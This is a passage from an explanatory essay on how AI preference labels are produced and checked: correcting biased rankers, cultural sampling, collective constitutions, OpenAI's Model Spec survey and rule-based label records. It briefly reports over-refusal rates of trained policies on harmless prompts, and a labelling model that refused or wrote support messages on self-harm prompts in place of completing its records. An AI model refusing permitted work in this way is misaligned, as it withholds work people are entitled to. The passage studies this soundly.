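| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with a weak ranker | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed 77 to 92% of the gap in the first three tests and 60% in the last. The last test is the most relevant because reversing labels at random doesn't imitate a consistent bias, such as a ranker taking every refusal literally. However, Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels in that test and graded the results, so preference leakage may have inflated the 60% figure.

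The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. When the ranker is wrong 40% of the time, such a policy might have done just as well.

A second method from the same paper, DIPO, doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers. It raised the win rate on summaries from 66.2% to 71.7%, while using correct labels throughout gave 85.3%. An existing method reached 73.1%, so dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption had limited practical benefit here.

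### When the human sample is narrow

The correction moves the ranker's labels towards the views of whoever labelled the sample. Suppose the ranker's labels reflect taarof and favour insisting in 65% of the pairs, but the developer recruits 500 people in Ohio, who favour it in 20%. The method treats the 45-point difference as the ranker's bias and removes it. The policy then learns the wrong advice for Iran, while the developer believes people have checked it.

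The weights don't prevent this, because they adjust for which answers appear in the sample, not for who judged them. In one of their dialogue tests, Xia and colleagues treated the labels in Anthropic's public preference data as correct, and the method doesn't check whose views such labels represent.

A mixed sample can fail too, because it may include very few labels from some cultures. If Iranians make up 2% of the raters and all raters get random questions, a sample of 500 labels contains only about ten of theirs, far too few to correct how the ranker orders answers about Iranian hospitality. A developer should estimate a separate correction for each culture, using raters who know it, and leave the ranker uncorrected for cultures with too few labels. On contested questions, the developer should also keep the raters' disagreement instead of reducing it to a majority verdict.

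### People write the standard and the ranker applies it

People can also influence every label at once by writing the principles that the ranker applies. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, argues that asking people for rubrics is promising because models can then do the grading, but adds that researchers still need to test whether a model guided by such rubrics judges as people do.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. To reduce duplicates, each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant ideas and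 offensive text.

The researchers then grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score, called group-aware consensus, favours statements that both groups accept. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller support a statement, it has 75% support overall but scores only 0.36. A statement with 75% support in each group scores 0.56.

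Huang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. In effect, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, or roughly 85% agreement in both groups. They merged similar statements into principles to form a public constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's.

The public model showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow each principle.

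*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses the objection, because neither of the two groups can outvote the other. But a minority too small to form its own group gets little protection. If Iranian Americans made up 1% of a group, a statement they all rejected could still win 99% agreement there. The high threshold also favours principles that hardly anyone disputes, so they would give a ranker little guidance on abortion or the brother's secret.

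### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge examples rather than write principles. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored some rubric items and wrote others. They had to read English but could write in their own language.

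OpenAI also had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure doesn't show how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Spec. A simple control would be to rerun the ranker without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would have contributed little.

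OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But it becomes impractical for a researcher to read every response as the number of participants grows.

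Company staff then decided which proposals to accept, using the public's input as evidence. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences, but not proposals on tailored political content or erotica. Such a review is reasonable because a participant who likes one persuasive political message hasn't considered what happens when a model writes a million of them, each aimed at a different voter.

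OpenAI lists other limits. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it focused on preferences they shared, leaving their disagreements for later research. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an undated page, that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Both projects gave people more influence than a crowdworker has by assigning a single label. They also published their data, so outsiders can check how the public's answers became the final text. But participants can't find out from either project whether a ranker applied that text as they intended.

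### Recording how each label came about

To check that, people need to see the smaller decisions behind each verdict. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model make only these smaller decisions. The model recorded the topic of each prompt and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted explicit steps and whether the answer was mostly a refusal. Eight written rules turned these attributes into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determined which answer was better. If no rule applied, the pair got no label.

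A hospitality version might record that the user is in Iran, that the guest has refused once, that the guest has given no medical reason and that the answer recommends offering again. If the model wrongly records "I'm so full" as a medical reason, the rules will favour an answer that recommends not offering again. An Iranian who reads the record can point out the error, and the developer can correct it and recompute the label without running the model again. The developer can also recompute every label this way after changing a rule.

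Lyu and Rahmani used a solver program to confirm that the rules never contradict one another. No rule applied to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes. The researchers used the stored records to reproduce all 465 preference labels in their training set.

The same language model reversed 93 of 443 labels, or 21%, when asked for verdicts directly. That doesn't show which version was right, but a person can use the records to examine each rule-based label and decide. Policies trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for policies trained on the direct verdicts. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The rule-based method selected the pairs, so this isn't a general comparison of the two methods.

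A reproducible label can still be wrong. Six people checked the attributes of 200 prompts, but nobody checked the attributes of the answers. The model agreed well with the people's most common answer on whether a user wanted a specific method (kappa 0.87), but much less on whether the user wanted explicit steps (0.46). The model marked 43 prompts as requesting steps when the people did not. That attribute can decide whether a refusal counts as justified, so an error in it can reverse a label.

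The model also failed to produce a valid record for eight of the 200 prompts, writing a refusal or a message of support instead. All eight were among the 22 prompts labelled as harmful and related to self-harm. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate of 96% would miss that the method failed on more than a third of the most serious prompts.

The rules can also be crude. One rule marks an answer as harmful if it responds substantively to a request for a method on a sensitive topic, even if it offers a safe alternative. Readers can at least see this rule and object to it. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test whether the records help auditors find more errors, which would be the most useful next experiment.

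### Who should judge which cases

A developer can use the following division as a starting point and change it when one of the warning signs appears.

| Type of case | Who judges | Sign that the arrangement is failing |
|---|---|---|
| What a custom requires | People from the culture write the norm, and others from there check it | Local people reject answers that match the written norm |
| Whether an answer fits a written norm | The ranker, with people checking a random sample | Agreement falls on new questions, or the ranker applies norms to situations they don't cover |
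| Questions that the triage model flags | People from each culture concerned | Flagged questions divide cultures no more often than randomly chosen ones |
| Questions that the triage model doesn't flag | The ranker, corrected with a random human sample | The sample contains many sensitive questions, or several from one culture or topic |
| Choices between contested values | People decide how the model should answer, and the ranker applies their decision | Labels favour one side although the decision was to present both |
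| Self-harm and other urgent cases | People with relevant training | Missing or invalid labels cluster in these cases |
| Whether training improved the policy | People, and a model unrelated to the ranker | The gains appear only when the ranker or a related model does the grading |
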